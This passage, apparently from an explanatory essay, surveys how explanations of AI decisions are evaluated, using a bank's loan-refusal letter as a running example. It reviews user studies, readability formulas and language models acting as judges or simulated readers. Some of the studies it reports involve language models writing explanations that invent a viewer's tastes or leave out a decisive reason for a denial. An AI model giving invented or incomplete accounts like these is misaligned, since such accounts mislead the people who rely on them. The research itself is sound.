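Unlike the loan model, which can only approve or refuse, a language model can write almost anything, so a researcher first has to decide which predictions count as correct. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, avoided this problem by using yes-or-no questions. They showed 28 people a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. Participants did this first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

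Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth call the explanations helpful, which overstates such a small gain. Some of the increase in confidence may come from seeing each question a second time. In some cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

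Accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the follow-ups. People were right more than 80% of the time when a follow-up changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, when it reversed an assumption behind the original question. A researcher could make the same model look predictable or unpredictable by choosing different follow-ups.

With a capable model, there is a further difficulty. If people know the answer to a question themselves, they can usually predict the model's answer by assuming it will be right. If they don't know, an explanation of one answer seldom contains the facts they need for the next. Research described in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* fits this account, since explanations of longer generated answers helped people more on tasks that depend on a skill than on those that depend on knowledge. (Researchers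 sometimes have language models take these tests instead of people, but the same paper warns that the models can bypass the explanation.)

For non-experts, it is probably more useful to test narrower predictions, such as whether a chatbot will refuse a request or what kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

Researchers can also test whether people can read an explanation of what happens inside the model, instead of testing prediction. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a website that displays technical analyses of a language model with plain-language text written by a second AI model. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used its three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices in language models averaged 95%, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%.

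Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the system reduced barriers for novices. Their data can't establish this, because no group used the pages without the AI text, and the questions may have been easy. The link between experience and score was not statistically significant, but with only 18 people the study could have missed a strong one. Participants also often asked the researcher in the room for context, which someone using the website at home couldn't do. A novice who studies computer science is also very different from the loan applicant.

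### A six-question test for the loan letter

Writing the test reveals another gap in the letter. The applicant can't tell from "With your card use at 55% of the limit, we would have approved the loan" whether 70% would also have been enough. The bank should change it to "We would have approved the loan if your card use had been 55% or less and nothing else had changed." With that change and the earlier sentence about late payments, the bank could ask these six questions, each with the option "Cannot tell from this letter".

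1. Which of these counted most against you: card use, recent applications, late payments or income?
2. Did your income help your application, hurt it or make no difference?
3. Someone has the same details as you but uses 40% of her card limit. Would the bank have approved her?
4. A friend says you would have got the loan without the two late payments. Is your friend right?
5. Would card use of 70% have been low enough, with everything else the same?
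6. Would you have got the loan if you had made no recent credit applications, with everything else the same?

Here are the answers of two invented readers, Marta and Joel:

| Question | Right answer | Marta | Joel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recall | Card use | Card use | Card use |
| 2. Recall | It helped | It helped | **Cannot tell** |
| 3. Simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Verification | No | **Yes** | No |
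| 5. Effect of a change | No | No | **Cannot tell** |
| 6. Limits | Cannot tell | **Yes** | Cannot tell |
| **Score** | | **4 out of 6** | **4 out of 6** |

Marta seems to think that removing any one of the three reasons would have been enough. She might wait six months without applying for credit, then apply again with the same card use and be refused with a score of 41. Joel missed two facts in the letter, but he didn't believe anything false. He may need to phone the bank, which is a smaller problem than Marta's mistake could cause her. The bank should therefore report the question about limits separately and look at the wrong answers as well as the totals.

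A reader who answers "no" to question 6 is right about the model, since 41 is below the pass mark, but can't have learned this from the letter. The bank should count that answer as an out-of-scope inference. If many applicants want to know, the bank could add the answer to the letter and replace the question.

Random guessing would get about 1.8 questions right. Choosing "cannot tell" every time would score only one point, whereas the same strategy would score six out of ten in the Explanation Navigator test. But a single question about limits is weak evidence of what an individual understands, because anyone has a one-in-three chance of guessing the answer. The bank could write several such questions, for example "Does card use count most for every applicant?", and give each reader a different one.

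Prior knowledge is harder to control for than guessing. As in any simulation test, the bank needs a comparison group, in this case one that sees only the applicant's details and the refusal. Question 2 is useful because many people would expect income to be the problem, so they would tend to answer incorrectly if they relied on common sense.

A practice question can show people how to use the "cannot tell" option, but the bank shouldn't exclude those who get it wrong. Hase and Bansal screened out two low-scoring students, and Geng and colleagues excluded people who failed a practice session. That is reasonable for comparing methods among people who understand the task, but the bank has to write to every applicant it refuses, including those who would fail the practice question. Their answers may be the most useful it gets.

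The number of people matters more than the number of answers, because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 students, but most of their estimates were uncertain by about 9 points or more in either direction. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports image experiments with 22 to 32 people per group after screening. In *InterroLang* (2023), six people took the simulation test, and four of them had co-written the paper.

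The bank would need about 350 readers for each version of the letter to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct on one question. With 100 per version, it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. It can still learn a lot from far fewer people while the letter is a draft. If seven of the first ten readers make Marta's mistake, the bank should rewrite the letter before recruiting anyone else.

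## Checking whether understanding improves decisions

A reader could answer all six questions correctly and still make the wrong decision. Suppose the applicant's card company doubled her limit to 2,000 last month, but the bank's records still show 1,000. She owes 850, so she is using 42.5% of her limit. With the right figure, the model would have approved her. If she trusts the letter's 85%, she might pay 300 off her card to reach 55% and apply again, when she should have asked the bank to correct its records.

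The comprehension test wouldn't reveal this, because the letter and the model use the same wrong figure. Other readers may understand the letter perfectly but lack the money to act on it, or they might have made the same choice without it.

A loan officer can make a similar mistake, since knowing what the model will predict is different from knowing whether a borrower will repay. Most experiments on decisions study people in the officer's position, who get advice from a model and then make the final judgment.

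### Four experiments on apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who treat interpretability as something researchers can observe only through its effects, ran four such experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

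Some people had this two-feature model, and others had an eight-feature version that also used facts such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, half saw the model's workings and half saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so almost the only difference between the groups was how the model looked.

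The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, those with a model did three things for each of 12 new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the real price. The researchers calculated three numbers from these answers:

- **Simulation error** is the distance between the person's guess of the model's prediction and the prediction itself.
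- **Deviation** is the distance between the person's price estimate and the model's prediction.
- **Prediction error** is the distance between the person's price estimate and the actual price.

Apartment 11 had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model's prediction was 2 × $350,000 + 750 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,190,000, which participants saw as $1.2 million. The apartment had sold for $649,000. The model was so far off because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Here are two invented participants:

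| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Guess of the model's prediction | $1.2 million | $0.9 million |
| Estimate of the real price | $1.1 million | $0.8 million |
| Simulation error | $0 | $300,000 |
| Deviation | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Prediction error | $451,000 | $151,000 |

Ana understands the model perfectly, but her price estimate is off by three times as much as Ben's. Ben's independence from the model would make his estimates worse for other apartments. For example, Apartment 8 sold for $1.7 million, exactly the price the model displayed, so any deviation from it was a mistake.

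On the ten ordinary apartments, people with the open two-feature model were the best at simulating their model. But their own price estimates were no closer to its predictions than the estimates of people with the hidden eight-feature model were to that model's predictions. Following the model more closely would have helped, because its predictions were more accurate on average than people's adjusted estimates. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between groups in how far estimates were from predictions, so it could have missed a smaller one.

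Apartment 12, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at $1.5 million, and people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to that inflated price than people who couldn't. People who could see the workings also made larger prediction errors on apartment 11, though the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model's price. People without a model did better on apartment 11 than people with a model.

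A second experiment with 750 new participants divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were nearly the same.

The third experiment changed the order. Its 1,000 participants estimated all 12 prices before they heard about any model, then saw the predictions and revised their estimates. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves towards a piece of advice:

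weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If Ben first guessed $0.7 million and moved to $0.8 million after seeing the model's prediction of $1.2 million, his weight of advice would be 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Adopting the model's prediction would give 1, and moving halfway to it would give 0.5. Again, people did not give significantly more weight to the open two-feature model than to the hidden eight-feature one. But this time, people who saw a model's workings were no worse at correcting its mistakes on the unusual apartments.

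The researchers suspected information overload. In the first two experiments, the coefficients may have distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In the third, people had already looked at each apartment without the coefficients. They also made their final estimates with their own first price in view, rather than their guess of the model's prediction.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, therefore dropped the guessing step and warned half the participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the workings again did worse on both unusual apartments, but the difference was not significant on either apartment when people were warned.

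This fits the overload account, and so do the first two experiments, where the open eight-feature model showed people the most and led to the worst results on all three measures. But a visible formula may also make a bad price look justified, and a warning would counter that too. For one of the two apartments, the remaining difference could be due to chance but was not clearly zero (p = 0.10). The experiments are stronger evidence that seeing a model's workings can stop people from correcting it than they are for any particular explanation of why.

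The bank could flag unusual applicants for its loan officers and ask the officers for their own view before showing them the score. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend both. They tested flagging directly in their fourth experiment, but have only indirect evidence, from their third, that forming a view first would help.

### When people stop predicting and start deciding

If an explanation that helps people predict an AI's output doesn't always help them make better decisions, a simulation test might favour the wrong explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared simulation and decision tests using the same 24 photographs of food. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. Its explanations either showed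 four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
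| Actual task: people who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Actual task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preference and trust both reversed between the proxy task and the actual task, so neither could be predicted from the proxy task. Within the actual task, preference and trust also did not predict who would catch the AI's mistakes. People preferred the ingredient list but were more likely to make an error by following it. Repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

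The evidence against simulation scores is less complete. People predicted the AI's answers equally well with both explanations, and their overall accuracy in the actual task did not differ significantly either. The proxy task missed only the difference in their accuracy on plates the AI had got wrong, though a bank would probably care most about that difference.

Explanations did help in this study. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendation, and 74% when they also got an explanation, though only 19 people received the recommendation by itself.

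Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the reversal. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision from it, but someone judging a plate of food can just glance at the recommendation. When 11 more people did the actual task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Applicants may therefore read a bank's letter much more carefully when someone sits beside them and asks them to talk through it than they will at home.

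### Larger and newer studies

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between two answers. People who had AI advice with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who had the advice alone was only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16. That would put the average person with an explanation ahead of about 54% of people with the advice alone.

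Even that gain may be overstated, since it was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it could easily be due to chance. Whether an explanation listed features, gave examples or described a counterfactual made no significant difference. Haag excluded simulation studies, in which people predict the model's output, so the result applies only to decisions.

Better prose doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

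None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but further analysis suggested that the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Among people given persuasive explanations, 23% were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31% of those given a neutral explanation or none. This difference was not statistically significant.

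*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest recent result in favour of explanations. In an online study, 4,302 people decided whether sentences from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. The explanation named the words behind the AI's suggestion, such as "normal" and "clear". The odds of a correct final answer were about 54% higher with an explanation than with the suggestion alone.

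The benefit was clearest for sentences that people without AI help had got wrong. When the AI was right about one of these, 88.9% of final answers were correct with an explanation and 76.4% without one. Each final answer was the majority verdict of three people, so the figures don't measure how often an individual would be right. The data are from 2019 and the AI was much simpler than those people use today, but a reader's task has changed less. The explanation pointed to words in the sentence that anyone could check, whereas a person reading about a student's predicted grade can't check whether the student passed.

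Reviews differ on how often explanations help doctors. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies.

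Much of the second count comes from comparing the same doctors before and after they received AI help. In one study, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations. This kind of comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the AI's advice. Based on Haag's figures, the advice alone appears to account for most of the benefit.

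Explanations may help more when people can learn from the outcomes of their decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of 74 studies, reports that explanations tended to help when people also received feedback on outcomes. Feedback wasn't enough in the study by Marusich and colleagues, who told participants the right answer after every case. A loan officer might learn from hundreds of past loans, but the applicant gets one letter and perhaps one chance to respond.

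Understanding an AI can also help people decide when to use it. In two paid experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts in a field made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who were first given an explanation of the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability, which improved their choices about when to delegate. A study that measured only the accuracy of their own predictions would have missed this benefit.

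### Changing something or contesting the refusal

A refused loan applicant has to choose between changing something about her finances and challenging the bank. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats these as opposite responses. Advice on what to change assumes that the bank judged her correctly and that she must become a safer borrower. An applicant who contests the refusal believes she would have repaid the loan without changing anything, and she needs evidence that the decision was wrong.

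Studies of the first response have mostly measured what people like and accept. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes one study in which people benefited more from ruling out changes, or setting limits on them, than from ranking features by priority. In another, people who found the recommended change reasonable were much more likely to accept the automated decision. But acceptance is a poor measure of success for the applicant with the outdated card limit. Paying off 300 might seem reasonable to her, and she would then accept a refusal she should have challenged.

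Research on contesting decisions offers more arguments than experiments. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a hypothetical applicant whose bank rejects her, citing a short credit history and too much debt relative to her income. She understands the reasons but has no way to show that the decision was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that some evidence useful for contesting a decision doesn't explain it. For instance, the applicant could make a stronger case if she knew that the model had been very uncertain about her.

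Both arguments apply to the loan letter. She could easily miss the outdated limit, because the letter gives her card use only as a percentage that she may never have calculated. If the bank printed the balance of 850 and the limit of 1,000 beside the percentage, she could compare both with her card statement in a few seconds.

### Whether only decisions count

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, would value an explanation solely by how much it improves decisions. They begin with an ideal reasoner who knows all the facts about a case, the model's prediction, and how both relate to the true outcome. A program computes the explanation from those facts and that prediction, so it gives this reasoner no new information. If explanations help people, it must be because people don't fully use the information they already have.

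This gives a researcher an upper limit to compare results against. Suppose 80% of a bank's borderline applicants would repay, so an officer who approved all of them would be right 80% of the time. An officer who made perfect use of the applicants' files would be right 90% of the time. If officers who see only the score are right 86% of the time, adding an explanation can improve their accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. An explanation that adds 1 point achieves a quarter of the possible improvement. If officers were already right 90% of the time, the bank could predict without an experiment that an explanation would not help.

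Guo and colleagues used this approach to re-analyse two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without explanations. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's output raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained little information that people had not already used, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

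The first experiment also shows a weakness in judging explanations by decisions alone. Highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, nearly as much as the real explanation did. Random highlights can't teach anyone how an AI recognises fake reviews, but they may have encouraged people to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were. If the AI had been worse than its users, following it more often would have lowered their accuracy.

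Outcomes depend on more than trust. An applicant may understand the letter and still lose her appeal because she writes poorly or because the law is against her. *Beyond Explanation* mentions six platform cases in which the algorithm received full scrutiny, all of which failed on points of legal doctrine. It would be odd to conclude from those failures that nobody had understood the algorithm.

If only the accuracy of decisions matters, there may also be no reason to explain anything. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared giving people AI advice and explanations with a method that collected human and AI judgments separately and then combined them. Combining judgments was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain advice, while combining judgments raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The method did worse at detecting fake hotel reviews,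 where people alone were barely better than chance. A hospital or bank that cared only about accuracy might sensibly combine judgments, but a refused applicant would have no reasons to examine or dispute.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also list benefits that their price estimates couldn't capture, such as letting policymakers check that a model used in court does not rely on race. Another benefit is that reading the formula showed the researchers that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which is why they designed the apartment with three. Participants were worse at correcting the model when they could see its workings, but they had a price to estimate, whereas the researchers were looking for faults and had time to do it.

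So the two sides are partly talking about different readers. A loan officer's job is to make good lending decisions, so Guo and colleagues seem right that an explanation which never improves those decisions has failed. But the applicant needs to understand the refusal so that she can decide whether to contest it. If she reads the reasons, checks them and correctly concludes that there is nothing to contest, she may behave exactly like someone who threw the letter away.

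### A decision test for the loan letter

The bank can get around this last problem by giving some readers a refusal that deserves a challenge and others one that doesn't. It could recruit 600 people, give each a card statement, and randomly assign them to one of three letters. For half the readers of each letter, the bank's records would show an outdated card limit. Readers would then choose whether to ask for a correction. Here are some invented results:

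| Letter | Asked for a correction when the record was wrong | Asked when the record was right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current letter | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Adds a strong reminder of the right to challenge | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Adds the balance and limit that the bank used | 65% | 12% | 53 points |

The reminder makes everyone more likely to complain, without making them better at telling when they should. Because it doubles the number of justified requests, a bank that counted only those would think it had worked almost as well as the added figures. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly recommends measuring whether people know when to rely on an AI and when to override it, rather than only how confident they feel.

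All three letters could score the same on the comprehension test, since none of its six questions covers whether the 85% is true. The test would still be useful if the third letter failed. Readers who couldn't say which data the bank had used would need a clearer letter. Those who could, but didn't ask for a correction, might need an easier way to reach the bank.

Volunteers with an invented card statement have nothing at stake, so the bank should also follow real applicants. It could send the two better letters to randomly chosen groups and count how many errors each group finds, how many correction requests staff uphold, and how many people get a loan when they next apply. The loan count will take months to collect and depends heavily on people's incomes and luck. The number of upheld requests is a more direct measure, if the staff who judge them don't know which letter the applicant received.

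## Using automatic measures in place of people

The bank's decision test would take 600 readers and then months of tracking real applicants. Most papers on explainable AI don't seem to involve any readers. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the academic database Scopus and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had a title or abstract suggesting that people had evaluated something. The team read those papers and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the total.

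The search probably missed a lot of studies. To be one of the 253, a paper needed a word like "human" or "user" in its title or abstract, closely followed by a word like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The search terms didn't include "user study" or "participants", so an abstract that said "we ran a user study with 200 participants" would not have counted. The search also missed any experiment described only in the body of the paper.

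Suh and colleagues reply that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five papers tested with users, almost 30 times the 0.7% share. Those conferences are selective, so neither figure describes the whole field, but 0.7% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. By either figure, most papers did not test with people. Some of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part.

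Researchers who don't test explanations on people substitute a formula or, increasingly, a language model. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) proposes a system that adapts its explanations to many kinds of user. The paper calls testing with end users "not feasible" and suggests simulated users and an AI judge instead.

### Readability formulas

The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached to follow a text:

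grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your card use was too high. | 6 | 6 | −1.5 |
| Your revolving utilisation ratio exceeded the permitted threshold. | 8 | 21 | 18.5 |
| Your pay was far too low. | 6 | 6 | −1.5 |

For the second sentence, the calculation is 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 21/8 − 15.59 = 18.5, which is beyond a university degree. The formula correctly separates the first two sentences. But the third sentence gets the same grade as the first, even though it is false, because income helped the applicant. "High too was use card your" would also get that grade, since word order doesn't affect the counts.

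The formula can also give a worse letter a better score. The bank's sentence "We would have approved the loan if your card use had been 55% or less and nothing else had changed" scores 7.6, counting "55%" as one word of five syllables. Without the last five words it scores 6.0, but the applicant no longer learns that the statement holds only if the rest of her record stays the same.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid, the measure that researchers in this area use most, had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings. The best formula reached 0.37, and five language models reached 0.45 to 0.56. One summary mentioned "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explained that it was "a very serious lung disease". People found the summary easy, rating it 4.05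 out of 5, but most of the formulas put it at college level or higher because they counted the long words and could not account for the definition.

The formulas did better in *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), which used five collections of English texts. The strength of the rank correlation between Flesch-Kincaid grades and human judgments ranged from 0.15 to 0.58 across the collections. Language models again did best, reaching 0.73. Belem and colleagues also examined the reasons people gave for 90 of the judgments. People mentioned wording most often, but also examples, analogies and whether a topic belonged in school or university.

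Both studies used people's judgments of how easy a text seemed as the benchmark. An automatic measure that matched those judgments perfectly would still measure perceived understanding, which can be high even when a letter explains nothing.

### A score that multiplies three properties

Some researchers combine several properties into one number. Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, proposes this score:

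E(R, X) = I(R) × C(X) × U(X)

- **R** is the relation between the system's inputs and outputs, and **X** is the explanation.
- **I(R)**, which Porcedda calls interpretability, is how far anyone can identify that relation. It is 1 for a fully open model, whatever the reader knows, so it differs from interpretability in Gilpin and colleagues' sense.
- **C(X)**, completeness, is how closely the explanation follows R.
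- **U(X)**, understandability, is how well a user can reproduce the system's behaviour from the explanation.

Nobody measures U by asking users to reproduce anything. Porcedda calculates it from the explanation's complexity, ω, and the complexity the user can tolerate, ω_b:

U = exp(−(ω ÷ 3ω_b)²)

For an if-then rule, ω is the number of conditions minus one, multiplied by the number of conditions per feature. The bank's rule has three conditions on three features, so ω = (3 − 1) × 3/3 = 2. The loan model is open, so I = 1. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer for some applicants, so that C is 0.8.

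| Tolerable complexity, ω_b | U | E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The same rule can look mediocre or fairly good depending on ω_b, and Porcedda never estimates ω_b for any reader.

No evidence supports the shape of the curve either. Porcedda decided in advance that U should start at 1, be about 0.9 when ω equals ω_b, and fall towards zero, with flat stretches at both ends. The 3 in the formula is there to produce the 0.9. A second curve in the paper, based on the hyperbolic tangent, meets the same requirements. At six times the tolerable complexity, the first curve gives 0.02 and the second gives 0.07, and the paper has no data showing which is more accurate. Researchers could compare them by giving people rules of different lengths and counting how many cases they predict correctly.

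Unlike a readability formula, the score should penalise a false explanation, which would lose points on C. But a rule with one condition has zero complexity, so it counts as perfectly understandable even if it reads "Revolving utilisation exceeds tolerance". Multiplying C by U also hides which of them is low. A letter with C = 0.9 and U = 0.5 gets the same score as one with C = 0.5 and U = 0.9, although the first will confuse people and the second will mislead them. In practice, raising C can also lower U. In a user study by Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024), *How well can a large language model explain business processes*, giving a language model richer information made its explanations seem more faithful but harder to interpret.

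Porcedda's rule for combining explanations is harder to defend. The total for two explanations is the higher score plus the lower score multiplied by (1 − the higher score), so adding an explanation can never reduce the total. Ten poor explanations scoring 0.2 each would total 0.89. The bank could therefore raise the score of almost any letter by adding more explanations, even poor ones.

Other measures have the same gap as composite scores. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, collected properties of explanations from 29 papers, including several that can be measured without users, and noted that little evidence connects such properties to whether explanations work in real situations.

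### Language models as judges

A language model can at least respond to what a sentence means, but how well its verdicts match people's depends mostly on the question. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), three models' yes-or-no verdicts on 60 explanations of forecasts matched those of the majority of human judges 92% to 93% of the time. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), models and 12 people judged 24 explanations of software failures. The models and people largely agreed on whether an explanation gave the cause and something to do about it. They agreed less on whether it was brief enough, and the people also disagreed with each other about that. Agreement was lower on a task that needs legal training. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports at best fair agreement between models and one legal expert across 30 documents, and different models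 often gave conflicting verdicts on the same document.

Ratings of clarity and satisfaction are harder to match. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models and 216 people rate explanations of film recommendations. The closest model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the human ratings. The people hardly agreed with one another, so an average rating describes few individuals.

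The models and the people did rate the same version worst of the five. It was the only one whose writer, another language model, was given the recommender's actual reason. People's favourite came from a writer that was given no information about the viewer or the reason, so it invented a taste in films for the viewer. That version averaged 3.63 out of 5, compared with 3.12 for the truthful one. The truthful version was only about one sentence long, and longer explanations got higher ratings, so people may have been rewarding length rather than invention. They were also rating recommendations made for somebody else, which would make a false claim about the viewer's taste harder to spot.

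People and models also both gave higher ratings to texts that a Flesch formula scored as harder to read, and the tendency was stronger among the models. A bank that used model ratings to choose its letter could end up with a long, dense and inaccurate one. Making the models agree more closely with people wouldn't fix this, because people's ratings have the same weakness.

A more specific question can help. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for people whose requests were denied under a set of rules. In one example, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. The explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that acted on it would be refused again.

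Arunkumar could check every explanation against the rules by computer. When several rules applied, the correctness of an explanation's reasons predicted no better than chance whether acting on it could work. Of 17,859 explanations that fully covered one true reason, 37% would have left the person denied. AI judges approved nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge caught the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

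The loan letter would fail in the same way if it mentioned only the late payments. The bank can discover this by running its own model, without an AI judge. Arunkumar didn't test readers, so a letter could pass this check even if nobody understands it.

### Language models as lay readers

Instead of asking a model for its opinion, the bank could tell it to act as an applicant and take the comprehension test. But models are poor at imitating someone who doesn't understand. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 who had answered questions about short texts. The researchers told each model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes.

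| Who answered | Average correct |
|---|---|
| Pupils | 69% |
| Six language models playing a pupil | 96–99% |
| Random guessing | 38% |

Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the models did. Newer and more capable models were less realistic, so waiting for better ones may not help. Limiting how many facts a model could carry over from the text to the questions brought its scores closer to the pupils'.

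Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) had a similar problem with science news in *KnowledgeGain*. They asked 30 undergraduates questions before and after reading, and each question had an "I do not know" option. A model with a simple prompt was far too accurate and never chose that option. They then gave the model five reader profiles based on the students, made it answer from a short memory of the text, and had it assign probabilities to several options.

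The adjusted model's share of correct answers was off by about 10 percentage points on average after it was given a news article. Before that, the error was 15 points, because the model still had more knowledge than the students. This gap matters for the bank, since an applicant who has never heard of a credit score starts with much less knowledge than any model. The adjustment also required data from real people, in this case science and engineering students answering from memory. The bank would need to repeat the adjustment with applicants who have the letter in front of them.

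Longer texts may widen the gap between automatic measures and people's understanding. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) reports that a model simulating patients overestimated how well people understood long hospital discharge notes. *JRE-L* (2025), which describes a system for writing science journalism, reports poor results from asking a model to rate readability. The system therefore has a smaller, weaker model read each article and take notes. These notes may reveal a missing explanation, but a weak model doesn't necessarily struggle with the same things as a person who has never studied the subject.

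### Language models as test-takers

A third use is to have a model predict a system's output from an explanation, as people do in simulation tests. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a published experiment with seven models in place of the participants. The original experiment compared two types of explanation for an app that judged whether someone was over the drink-driving limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe.

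The best models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. They did well on the prediction task but badly on confidence. Their individual answers differed more from people's when the subject was the unfamiliar chemical, which is closer to reading about credit scoring for the first time. The models may also have seen the original study during training.

*ConSim* (2025), which uses models as test-takers on a much larger scale, cites this experiment as evidence that such tests tend to reach the same conclusions as human studies. One partly successful repetition is weak evidence for that, and *ConSim* says that these tests don't replace studies with people.

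The people in such comparisons are also often unlike the applicant. In the study by Hong and Roth, all 28 volunteers were students, and 18 chose the highest level of familiarity with language models. The bank would learn very little about its applicants from a simulated reader that matched these volunteers perfectly.

### Rejecting drafts before people read them

Automatic checks are still useful, because some letters don't deserve a reader's time. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, argues that every explanation should pass an automatic test of faithfulness before people see it, so that researchers don't trick their participants. For the loan letter, three checks could reject a draft:

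| Check | Draft it would reject | Bad draft it would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each reason with the table of points | "Your pay was far too low." | "Revolving utilisation exceeds tolerance." |
| Run the model again with the change the letter describes | "Without the late payments, we would have approved the loan." | "A utilisation ratio of 55% would have reversed the determination." |
| Give a capable language model the test questions and only the letter | The first version, which doesn't say whether the late payments decided the result | The version that Marta misread |

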